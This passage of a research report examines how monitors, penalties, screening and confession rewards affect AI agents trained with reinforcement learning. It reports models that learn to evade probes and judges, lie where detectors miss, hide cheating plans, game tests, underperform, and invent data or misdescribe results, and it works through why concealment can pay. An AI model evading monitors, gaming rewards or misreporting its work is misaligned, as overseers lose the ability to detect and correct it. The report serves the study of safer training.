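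The measured leak rate also depends on which model checks for leaks. The original checker had also labelled the classifier's training data. On 100 chains, it found leaks in 7.3% of the trained agent's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, found them in 14.3%. For the untrained agent, the figures were 38.3% and 52.0%. Switching to Opus 4.7 nearly doubled the trained agent's measured leak rate but raised the untrained agent's by only about a third. An agent that had partly adapted to its monitor would produce this pattern, although the sample is too small to establish it. Opus 4.7 could also work out what the trained agent was researching in 75.7% of runs, something the penalty did not target.

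A simple filter reduces leaks further by checking the agent's web queries and deleting the company's identifier and any names the agent has seen in private documents. It lowered the trained agent's leaks to 2.0% and barely changed task success. It also lowered the untrained agent's leaks from 34.0% to 11.6%, so training wasn't needed for much of the privacy gain. Deleting every name from the queries lowered the trained agent's leaks to 1.1%, but the agent then solved only 52.6% of the chains.

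Two other small models also leaked more after training for success alone and far less when training included the penalty. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, still leaked more after privacy training (3.7%) than before any training (0.7%). Before training, it sent only 0.3 web queries per run and solved 7.4% of the chains, so it had leaked little mostly because it rarely searched the web.

### Training only on clean successes

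Instead of penalising violations, a developer could train the agent to imitate only the attempts that succeed without one. This works like screening, except that it also discards attempts that follow the guidelines but fail.

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) tried this on an 8-billion-parameter agent that handles banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions, such as an order to send money to an attacker. A program checks each action against rules derived from a written policy. Imitating clean successes reduced violations only slightly more than imitating all successes, so Yu added a second stage that uses direct preference optimisation to train the agent to prefer a clean success to a rejected attempt at the same task. The table compares different choices of rejected attempt.

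| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitate all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitate clean successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then reject failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then reject any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then reject attempts in which an attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
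| Then reject attempts with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The filter had little effect because only 71 of the 570 successful attempts contained a violation, and in 26 of those the violation was an action that the user had requested and the program wrongly refused. Nearly all the information about violations was in the attempts that the filter threw away. When Yu used failures as the rejected examples, violations fell only if some of those failures contained violations. An agent apparently has to learn from violations specifically, which a gate makes difficult by giving them the same score as failures without violations.

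Yu also ended each violating example just after the forbidden action, so that the blame fell near it. When the examples ended at random points instead, 16.9% of attempts contained violations, compared with 9.2% in the matching run. This suggests that blaming the right step helps, but each version had only one run and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero.

Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions. On travel tasks that required it to change something, such as adding a calendar event, its success rate fell from 64.3% to zero, and it stopped creating even permitted calendar events. In a separate set of airline conversations, the agent produced by the second stage changed no bookings in 60 conversations, and its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%. Rejected examples can therefore lead to inaction without a numerical penalty, if they teach an agent to avoid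 a tool rather than just its forbidden uses.

Yu argues that the agent needs examples of both permitted and forbidden uses of each tool to learn the difference. Limiting the number of rejected examples per tool raised overall success to 43.9%, but the agent still solved none of the travel tasks that required a change.

Yu recommends leaving the checking program in place even after training, to block forbidden actions. The program intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's attempts and 39.2% of the untrained agent's, and no attacks succeeded in either case.

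## Monitored coding tasks: when sanctions teach concealment

The search agent trained for privacy had nearly twice the leak rate when an outside model did the checking, so it may have partly adapted to its monitor. Coding experiments can test for this more directly, because a program can check which attempts really involved cheating and compare them with those the monitor flagged.

### What hiding a violation is worth

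In the worked example, cheating reaches the target with probability s, and the monitor flags it with probability p. Concealment is anything that lowers p while the agent keeps cheating. Its value is how much the expected reward rises as p falls. The last column of the table uses s = 0.9 and P = 2.

| Design | Expected reward from cheating | Value of concealment per unit of p | Gain if p falls by 0.1 |
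|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | (1 − p)s | s | 0.09 |
| Penalty | s − pP | P | 0.20 |
| Gate and penalty together | (1 − p)s − pP | s + P | 0.29 |
| Constraint | s − pm | m | 0.1 × m |

With a gate, a model can gain at most the task reward by hiding its cheating. That limit doesn't exist with a penalty, so doubling P to deter cheating also doubles the model's gain from hiding it.

With a harsher penalty, the policy has to hide its cheating better before cheating is rewarded more than honest work. On the easy task, this happens once p falls below 0.35 if P = 1, but only below 0.08 if P = 10. The result then depends on whether the policy first learns to stop cheating or to cheat undetected.

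GRPO's standardisation weakens the link between the size of the penalty and how strongly training pushes the model to hide its cheating. In a group with five honest failures, two flagged cheats and one missed cheat, the missed cheat's advantage exceeds that of the flagged ones by 3.0 under a gate, 3.3 with P = 2 and 2.5 with P = 10. A large penalty has more effect in groups where nobody cheats, because a false flag there changes the reward by more than solving the task does, so more of the training is about avoiding flags.

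When a multiplier m sets the penalty, concealment also lowers the penalty for later violations. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the agent cheats in half its attempts. At p = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the measured cost is 0.475 and m rises. If concealment reduces p to 0.1, the measured cost is 0.075 and m falls, although the agent cheats as often as before. At that detection rate, it could cheat in every attempt and still meet the budget. This is a deduction from the update rule, and the experiments below don't test it because they use fixed penalties and screening.

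### A coding model and two simple monitors

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard programming puzzles. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could cheat by replacing the tests with its own. The researchers ran each design ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as a failure if cheats came to outnumber correct solutions or if correct solutions fell below half their starting rate.

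The simplest designs subtracted 3 points from any attempt that a probe or a judge model flagged, but most runs still ended in cheating. With the loophole closed, the models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

Some of this failure can be explained without concealment. A penalty of 3 cancels the reward for passing the tests, so a flagged cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure that compiled. Wong and colleagues' values for a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, mentioned in the worked example, come from 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 for cheating and 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 for an honest attempt. The second calculation uses the 35% success rate typical when cheating starts to rise sharply. The same formulas give the other rows of this table, using the error rates that the real monitors had on coding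 answers before training.

| Monitor | Cheats caught | Honest attempts flagged | Value of cheating | Value of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Cheating was a better option than honesty from the start against the probe, and about as good as honesty against the judge. Even a model that never learned to hide anything would therefore have had little reason to stay honest.

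By these figures, the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy should have done badly, but both simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors made errors at random, whereas the real ones became less accurate during training because the model shifted towards the kinds of cheating they missed.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were both about 85% accurate on the same answers before training, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring an answer helped one of them and hurt the other.

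A second judge is not a reliable check either. In three of the runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The confidence intervals are wide, but all three exclude zero.

### Stronger signals

Wong and colleagues then varied how much the monitor affected training. They compared a graded penalty proportional to the monitor's score, an all-or-nothing penalty applied above a threshold, and screening. They also set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution, and varied the threshold for a flag. To put the designs on one scale, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 training steps by the rest of the reward.

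The stronger the signal by this measure, the fewer runs ended in cheating (r = −0.65). Light penalties had no effect. At half weight, a flagged cheat still earned 2 points, while honest work without any false flags was worth 1.55, so cheating would have been the better choice even with a perfect monitor. The model had no need to hide its cheating, and it mostly cheated openly.

Stronger signals also led to more evasion of the probes. A probe reads a model's internal activations, so Wong and colleagues could run it on the original and trained models for the same text. If the trained model gets a lower score, its internal representations have shifted in a way that hides the behaviour from the probe. Signal strength correlated much more weakly with this shift (r = −0.24) than with cheating, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the shift and about 42% of the variation in cheating.

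In runs with a probe penalty, cheating first spread through cases that the probe already tended to miss. The representations shifted only after cheating had become the usual behaviour. The training algorithm received only the reward and had no access to the probe's workings, yet this was enough to produce the shift, contrary to an earlier result that Wong and colleagues cite.

At the strongest setting, a graded penalty weighted at twice the task reward, the model in 40% of runs stopped solving problems and produced worthless output that the monitor did not flag. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every attempt, and at this weight the average penalty at the start was close to the whole reward for a correct solution. In one run that Wong and colleagues examined closely, almost all the flags around the collapse were false positives. They class the collapse as evasion of the monitor,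 but it is also the kind of inaction the worked example predicts when expected false penalties exceed the reward for honest work.

The 40% figure comes from four of ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Degeneration was rare elsewhere, with 12 cases across all 670 training runs, and two of those cases were unrelated to a monitor's penalty.

### Screening against penalties

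With a probe as the monitor, screening eliminated the shift in internal representations. A penalty ranks flagged attempts below unflagged ones, so it rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, including changes to honest attempts. Screening removes flagged attempts from the comparison, so training does not push the policy away from them.

It did not stop the cheating, because a cheat that the probe missed still earned the full 3.5 points and training reinforced it. With judge models, screening worked no better than penalties.

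Wong and colleagues used perfectly accurate labels to screen out every cheat, but cheating still broke out in four of ten runs. They had defined a cheat as an attempt that replaced the tests and did not otherwise solve the problem. Attempts that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution therefore stayed in training with full reward, and failed attempts to cheat stayed in too. Training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests until it became general.

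A guideline against replacing the tests at all would have caught these attempts. The same choice came up for the research agent, where a developer can forbid opening the test answers or forbid only relying on them. The wider rule matters more under screening, because a model that never gets a negative score for cheating can't learn from such scores that similar behaviour is also unwelcome.

Screening tolerates false flags better than a penalty does, because wrongly discarding an honest attempt loses data but doesn't discourage honest work as a penalty would. The threshold for flagging can therefore be much lower. Wong and colleagues tested this in a second task, in which a model answered patients' medical questions. Some questions suggested a wrong diagnosis, and the reward gave half marks for agreeing with the patient's mistake. The original probe caught 18% of such answers and flagged 10%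 of acceptable ones. With a lower threshold, it caught 75% and flagged 48%. Combined with screening and easier questions, the lower threshold cut the rate of wrongful agreement by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, back to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points.

The probe did less well on a third task, writing short biographies. The reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, so the model invented them. The improved probe design reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty on this task. A stronger judge with a lower threshold cut that rate by 86.2 points. The share of true claims rose from 11% to 32%, still short of the 49% that training with balanced weights achieved. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention removed the cheating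 entirely without reducing performance somewhat, although a judge on the medical task came close.

### Good behaviour and a weakened monitor

A training run can make the monitor worse even if the model never cheats. In one of the coding runs, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of attempts at the start. The model never cheated, so all of those flags were false. By the end of training, the flags had almost disappeared and the model's internal representations had shifted.

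They then tested the probe on cheating answers from other runs. It detected 89% of them before this training and 48% afterwards. A developer who watched only the flags and the test results would have concluded that the training had completely succeeded. If the model later began to cheat, for instance after a change of task, the probe would miss about half the cases.

False flags alone can produce this result. When the probe flagged honest attempts, the penalty trained the model to look less suspicious to the probe, and that change also applied to attempts that would have deserved a flag.

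Wong and colleagues also trained a much better probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't cheat and its representations didn't shift. In seven runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the representations shifted as much as they had with the original probe. They doubt that training a probe this way for each production run would be practical, since the developer would have to do the run first.

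They recommend measuring the shift during training even when the outputs look fine. This requires keeping a copy of the original model for comparison.

### Easier problems

Cheating was less common when honest work succeeded more often. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on their hardest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on the easiest set. Easier problems also helped in runs that used a probe or a judge.

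If difficulty had no effect, a difference of ten runs to six would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The timing is stronger evidence, because cheating began on average 70 steps later on the easiest set, and a delay that large would rarely arise by chance. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier problems did not merely postpone the cheating.

On the easiest set, where the untrained model solved 49% of problems, honest work was worth about 2 points and undetected cheating 3.5, so a model choosing the higher reward would always have cheated. The difference likely arises because GRPO compares attempts within a group, here of 16. If one attempt cheats and no honest attempt succeeds, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87. If three honest attempts also succeed, each of the four gets √(12/4), or +1.73. If eight do, each of the nine gets √(7/9), or +0.88.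 A first, accidental cheat is therefore reinforced about half as strongly with eight honest successes as with three, and more honest attempts are reinforced equally alongside it.

Wong and colleagues tried giving partial credit for each test passed, which similarly gives honest attempts some reward when they fail, but saw no clear reduction in cheating.

Their results come from one small model that answered without reasoning, on tasks that each had a single known loophole. A program could label cheating exactly on the coding task, but the other two relied on judge models, which agreed with human checks 96% of the time for medical answers and 88.5% for biographical facts. A more capable model might find subtler ways past a monitor, but it might also solve more problems honestly and have less need to cheat. Wong and colleagues also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that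 models that learn to cheat in training can become misaligned more broadly.

### The length of the test

A short training run can make a monitor look safer than it is. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a graded penalty and compared two monitors built from the same labels. In the main 120-step runs, cheating rates differed by less than three percentage points. When training continued to 260–360 steps, the rate was 0% under one monitor and 50.9% under the other.

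That comparison covers six pairs of runs at one penalty weight. At half that weight, the monitor that had reached 0% did worse than the other monitor. The ranking therefore depended on the penalty weight as well as the length of training, so a developer would have to test their monitor with the penalty weight and training length they meant to use.

### When training with a lie detector gave honesty

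Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found conditions under which training with a monitor works. Their assistant answers questions about information in its instructions, and an answer that contradicts that information counts as a lie. An undetected lie earns 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A reward model learns from preferences based on these values, and the assistant then trains on the reward model's scores.

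A lie that the detector catches with probability p is worth 2 − 3p on this scale, so honesty should score higher whenever p is above one third. But GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector's hit rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. At a hit rate of 70%, an average lie would be worth −0.1, far less than an honest answer. But the trained models had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, so almost all their lies went undetected.

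The models stayed mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept them near an honest starting point. Direct preference optimisation held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model can't try out its own during training and has little chance to discover what gets past the detector.

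For the coding experiments, Wong and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the weak penalty may be one reason why evasion was so common. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use a strong KL penalty, because training for reasoning models uses ever smaller coefficients. They tested only one dataset, which didn't measure how useful an honest answer was, so their results don't show how much the penalty would have reduced performance.

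Many of the undetected lies still got higher detector scores than truthful answers, but not high enough to trigger a flag. A stricter threshold after training would have exposed many of them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to keep some monitoring out of training and use it to check for adaptation.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the grade

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, the reasoning can be that separate check, because a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. But if the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, training can teach the model to leave the plan out and keep cheating. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising such plans had this effect.

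*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. It advises developers to tune graders to penalise exploits but not to let automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The model is then penalised for what it does, and its reasoning stays available to a monitor that has no influence on the reward.

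This lowers the incentive to hide plans but may not remove it. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues, which found that training on outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning less revealing. A developer would have to check for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

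## Rewarding honest reports of violations and failures

Fines, like penalties in training, give offenders a reason to hide what they did. Becker argued in 1968 that a government can save money by raising a fine and catching fewer offenders while keeping the expected fine the same. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to make detection less likely. Because avoiding detection costs money, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best in this model. A developer could instead try to ensure that an AI system earns at least as much reward by admitting a violation as by hiding it.

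### The price of an admission

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how lenient the law should be towards people who come forward. An authority examines people with probability p and fines each offender it catches s. An offender who confesses pays r instead and avoids examination. Offenders who care only about the average outcome confess if r is at most ps, which is 100 when the fine is 1,000 and the chance of examination is 10%. If r equals ps, offenders expect to pay the same as before, so the number of offences doesn't change, but the authority no longer has to examine people who have confessed.

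Under a gate, the research agent has no reason to admit a violation once its cheating has reached the target, because admission earns 0 while silence is worth 1 − p, or 0.1 if the monitor catches 90% of cheats. If the developer rewards admission with 1 − p, the two options are equal, and a slightly higher reward makes admission better. Cheating that succeeds is still worth 0.1, so the reward for admission doesn't make it more attractive.

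In the penalty design, honest reports have to be rewarded with a smaller penalty rather than a bonus. The agent would lose pP instead of P for an admitted violation, or 1.8 instead of 2 in the worked example. In the constrained design, an admitted violation would add p to the cost instead of 1, which leaves the average measured cost the same.

The saving in enforcement effort in Kaplow and Shavell's model mostly disappears in training. They point out that police have to be at the roadside whether or not some drivers confess. Similarly, a monitor that reads every attempt has to run whether or not the AI system reports its violations. The developer would instead benefit from learning about the one cheat in ten that the monitor misses.

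### How an agent could exploit the payment

The argument above covers only cheating that has already succeeded. In the worked example, a tenth of cheating attempts miss the target. The agent earns nothing if it stays silent about those attempts, but would earn 0.1 by admitting them. If the developer rewards every admission, the value of cheating rises from 0.09 to 0.1, or from 0.05 to 0.1 for a cheat that works only half the time. The discounted penalty avoids this problem, because a failed cheat has the same expected penalty whether or not the agent admits it.

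An agent could also break the guideline just to get the reward for admitting it. If its honest work has failed, it can open the test answers at the end, admit it and get 0.1. On the hard task, it could skip the work altogether and get about twice the 0.0475 that honest work is worth. Rewarding admissions only in attempts that reached the target would prevent this. But it would also remove the reward for an agent that opens the answers by accident and admits it straight away, and the developer would want that report.

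If a developer rewards an agent for admitting that it cheated, the agent may be able to get the reward without cheating. Under a gate, an agent that fails the task and reports this honestly earns 0, so a false admission of cheating would earn more. The developer would have to check each admission, for example against a log of the files the agent opened.

The right reward for admitting a cheat also depends on p, the probability that the monitor catches it, which the developer can only estimate and which varies between cheats. Suppose the monitor catches half of the successful cheats 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, so the developer sets the reward for admitting at 0.1. Staying silent has an expected reward of 0.01 for the obvious cheats and 0.19 for the subtle ones, so the agent admits only the cheats that the monitor would almost certainly have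 caught. The average expected reward for a successful cheat rises from 0.1 to 0.145. Kaplow and Shavell similarly explain that some real offenders stay silent because they know they are unlikely to be caught.

This gets worse if the agent learns to hide its cheating. If hiding it brings p to 0.5, the reward for admitting it has to be 0.5, close to the 0.57 that honest work earns on the easy task.

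A small reward for admissions can also have a large effect under GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group. If an admission earns the only reward in its group, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as a lone success, including the cheating that came before the admission.

### Scoring the report separately

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, December 2025) gives one reward for a model's answer and another for the separate report it then writes on what it did. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the reward for the report depends on honesty, not task performance. A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever its answer earned. It can earn the same honesty reward by following the rules and accurately reporting that it did, so it gains nothing by cheating just to confess.

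The separation works only if the developer doesn't use the confession to cut the reward for the answer, because that would again give the model an incentive to stay silent. The expected reward for cheating under a gate is therefore still (1 − p)s. *Split Personality Training* reports that the confessions had a low false negative rate, so they missed little of the misbehaviour. But a model that confessed every time would have a false negative rate of zero even if it cheated as often as before. Confession training gives the developer better information about violations. It would reduce the violations themselves only if the developer acted on that information or if honesty spread to the rest of the model's behaviour.

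The grader still has to determine whether a report is true. Suppose it rewards reports that agree with the monitor. If the monitor catches cheating with probability p, an admission after cheating is rewarded with probability p and a denial with probability 1 − p, so admitting it earns more reward on average when p is above one half. After honest work, the truthful report earns more when the monitor's false positive rate is below one half. These conditions are much easier to meet than those for a penalty on the hard task. However, if the monitor catches a particular kind of cheating only 40% of the time, training would teach the model to deny it. A grader that checks the details of an admission could do better, because it can use those details to find the evidence.

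*Split Personality Training* objects that confession training changes the weights the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model works. This training therefore can't affect normal behaviour, which also means that learning to confess can't make the model cheat less.

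Examples can also teach a model to admit things without any reward. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 short conversations about school-level facts, with one right and one wrong answer for each of 385 questions. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. *Split Personality Training* reports that models trained this way also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, even though the examples covered only factual questions in subjects such as history and chemistry.

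Half of those examples teach the model to say that it has nothing to admit, which matters because a model can confess to something it hasn't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models about implanted behaviours, including a control model that had none. The control still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and the wording of the question largely determined what it confessed to. An evaluation of confession training therefore needs to include attempts where the model has nothing to admit, as well as attempts where it does.

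### Asking for a report without training

Asking for an honest report in the prompt would take less work. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model read the log of an agent that had sent two database queries, the broader of which never returned. It then had to answer a question that only the missing data could settle. In a preliminary check, the model said yes for all 110 logs when asked directly whether anything was missing, so it could notice the problem.

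In the main test, 73 of 100 answers to an ordinary request didn't mention the missing query. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" cut this to 9, but 83 of the answers then mentioned the problem and still relied on the old data.

Rocchia also asked for a structured record alongside the answer, with a section for unresolved items. The missing query appeared in only 29 of 100 records, and in 30 when he repeated the test. About 70% of the records included a statement that nothing was unresolved. In the repeat, the answers mentioned the missing query in the same 30 cases as the records, so the records revealed nothing about it that a reader couldn't learn from the answers.

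This doesn't show that trained confessions fail. The model wasn't trained to write these records or rewarded for making them honest, and it wrote the record together with the answer instead of afterwards. Rocchia also tested only one model in one scenario, using a record format from a tool he developed. He recommends checking any claim that nothing is unresolved against the log, where a program can easily find a query that never returned.

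### How much to pay for an honest failure

A research agent often has a failed study to report rather than a violation. A gate gives an honest report of that failure the same zero reward as a detected cheat, so the developer might add a reward for such reports.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when one answer earns a reward without any check. Suppose "I don't know" earns b, a correct answer earns r, and the model is right with probability q. An attempt then earns qr on average, so training tends to stop the model from attempting answers once b exceeds qr. In tests on logic problems, bug-finding and school mathematics, no run that started with qr above b ended with the model giving up on attempts.

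In some runs that started slightly below the threshold, the model also kept attempting problems, because it improved before the unchecked answer had replaced its attempts. This suggests starting with a low reward for giving up, relative to the reward for success, and raising it once the model is more capable. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way still attempted at least 67% of the relevant problems. Models trained at the final ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and reached at most 47% after 160 steps.

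Too large a reward for the answer that requires evidence can also backfire. Two code models received one reward for labeling a program correct and another for finding a bug that a checker could confirm. When the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the reward for labeling a program correct, both models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy, even though an invented bug earned nothing. A large reward for verified admissions might similarly lead to false admissions, even if the developer never rewards those.

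The research agent has an option that these models lacked, because it can try first and report failure afterwards. Suppose a gate pays 1 for reaching the target and b for an unflagged report that the agent didn't reach it. Honest work is then worth

(1 − f)(q + (1 − q)b).

With a reward of b = 0.2 for reporting failure on the hard task, honest work is worth about 0.228, reporting failure without trying is worth 0.2, and cheating is worth 0.092. The value for cheating assumes that an attempt to cheat also earns b if it misses the target and escapes detection. Honest work is the best of the three options for any b between about 0.05 and 0.49. Without this reward, cheating was worth more than honest work under the gate.

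Honest work scores only 0.028 higher than an immediate report of failure, so even a slight penalty for long attempts would make giving up score higher. The developer would do better to give less reward, or none, for a report of failure that doesn't come with evidence of real work.

### Studies that cannot be done

Sometimes the right decision is to stop at once. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests agents on 33 research tasks, each designed so that the honest response is to admit that it can't be completed as asked. One task asks for a maintenance schedule based on sensor readings, but the data file contains only column names. The agents can run code, read and write files, and end the session either by declaring the work done or by quitting with an explanation.

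Yang and colleagues ran seven models on every task and graded the 231 runs by hand. They found clear misconduct in 15.6% of runs, and either clear misconduct or less serious unsound work in 34.2%. The number of tasks with clear misconduct ranged from 1 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. In the sensor task, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows from the empty file, invented vibration and temperature figures, and ranked machines for maintenance.

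The agents' instructions never to stop because of errors or missing data may be partly to blame. Yang and colleagues ran the three missing-data tasks three times for each model, with and without these instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with made-up data | Runs that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid stopping | 36 of 63 | 13 of 63 |
| Don't forbid stopping | 35 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Without the pressure, the agents invented data just as often but nearly always said so. GPT-5.2 never made up data in its 18 repeated runs, although Yang and colleagues claim that all seven models did. When the instructions forbade stopping, the other six made up data in every run of two of the three tasks. Under the same instructions, no model made up data in the third task, which included a week of real data, enough for a limited analysis.

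Disclosing a problem should not be enough to earn a reward. Some agents admitted a limitation in one section of a report but left the tables and recommendations unchanged. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol added a warning but still answered from old data. A developer who rewarded the admission or warning alone would encourage this behavior.

Yang and colleagues argue that training should treat honest termination as a valid outcome of research, because current training rewards output and treats stopping as failure. They tested finished models and didn't train any, so they consider this explanation plausible but haven't shown that it's right. They also warn that an agent that stops too readily gives up on research it could have done. Tasks like theirs could be used to train an agent to stop only when it should, because the developer knows which data files are empty and can reward stopping only on those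 tasks.

### Finding violations in a full research record

For ordinary research tasks, nobody knows in advance what an honest report should contain, so the developer has to check the report against the record of the work. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this that uses two language models from different companies. The first reads the record section by section and lists possible violations. The second tests each one against the evidence and searches for any that the first missed. The system covers 14 kinds of violation, from invented citations to tampering with the scoring program.

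Seventeen AI researchers labelled the violations in 60 records averaging about 800 steps. RIDAR found 83.3% of these violations, and 87.1% of its findings matched one the researchers had labelled. With a weaker checking model, about 96% of its findings matched, but it found only 54% of the violations. If a gate relied on these detectors, the reward needed for an admission would rise from about 0.17 with the stronger checking model to 0.46 with the weaker one. With the weaker one, a grader that only compared confessions with the detector's findings would also give the model being trained little reason to tell the truth. Training against either detector would probably lower these detection rates further, as it did in the coding experiments.

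Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 new records from six combinations of models and agent software. It found violations in 299, with an average of 13.2 per record. A gate on all 14 kinds of violation would have given zero reward to every attempt but one. If 13% of findings are wrong here too, penalizing every finding would give the average attempt about 1.7 undeserved penalties.

More than half of the findings (57.6%) concerned misdescribed work or exaggerated results. One agent reported that the core models in its final system had been chosen in more than 90% of repeated tests. The actual figures for three of them were 95%, 62.5% and 55%, and a fourth had never been in those tests. Many of the violations therefore occur in the agent's own account of its work, so a reward for reporting needs an independent check of the report against the record.

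RIDAR flagged exploitation of test data or the scoring program in 88% of 60 runs on tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions. But Yang and colleagues found no misuse of test data in 21 runs and concluded that models have learned this rule well. RIDAR's definition of exploitation is broader, because it includes repeatedly adjusting a method to test results. Its agents could also access the hidden answers and call a scoring program, as the research agent in the worked example can.

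Siow and colleagues also tried telling agents about violations while the agents could still correct them. Before an agent could finish, a monitor reviewed the remaining record and sent back any problems it found. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 across 60 pairs of runs. The same model did the first reading for both the monitor and the final count, so the true improvement may be smaller. In the eight pairs where violations increased, the monitor had missed 85% of the violations that remained, and agents had rarely ignored its feedback.
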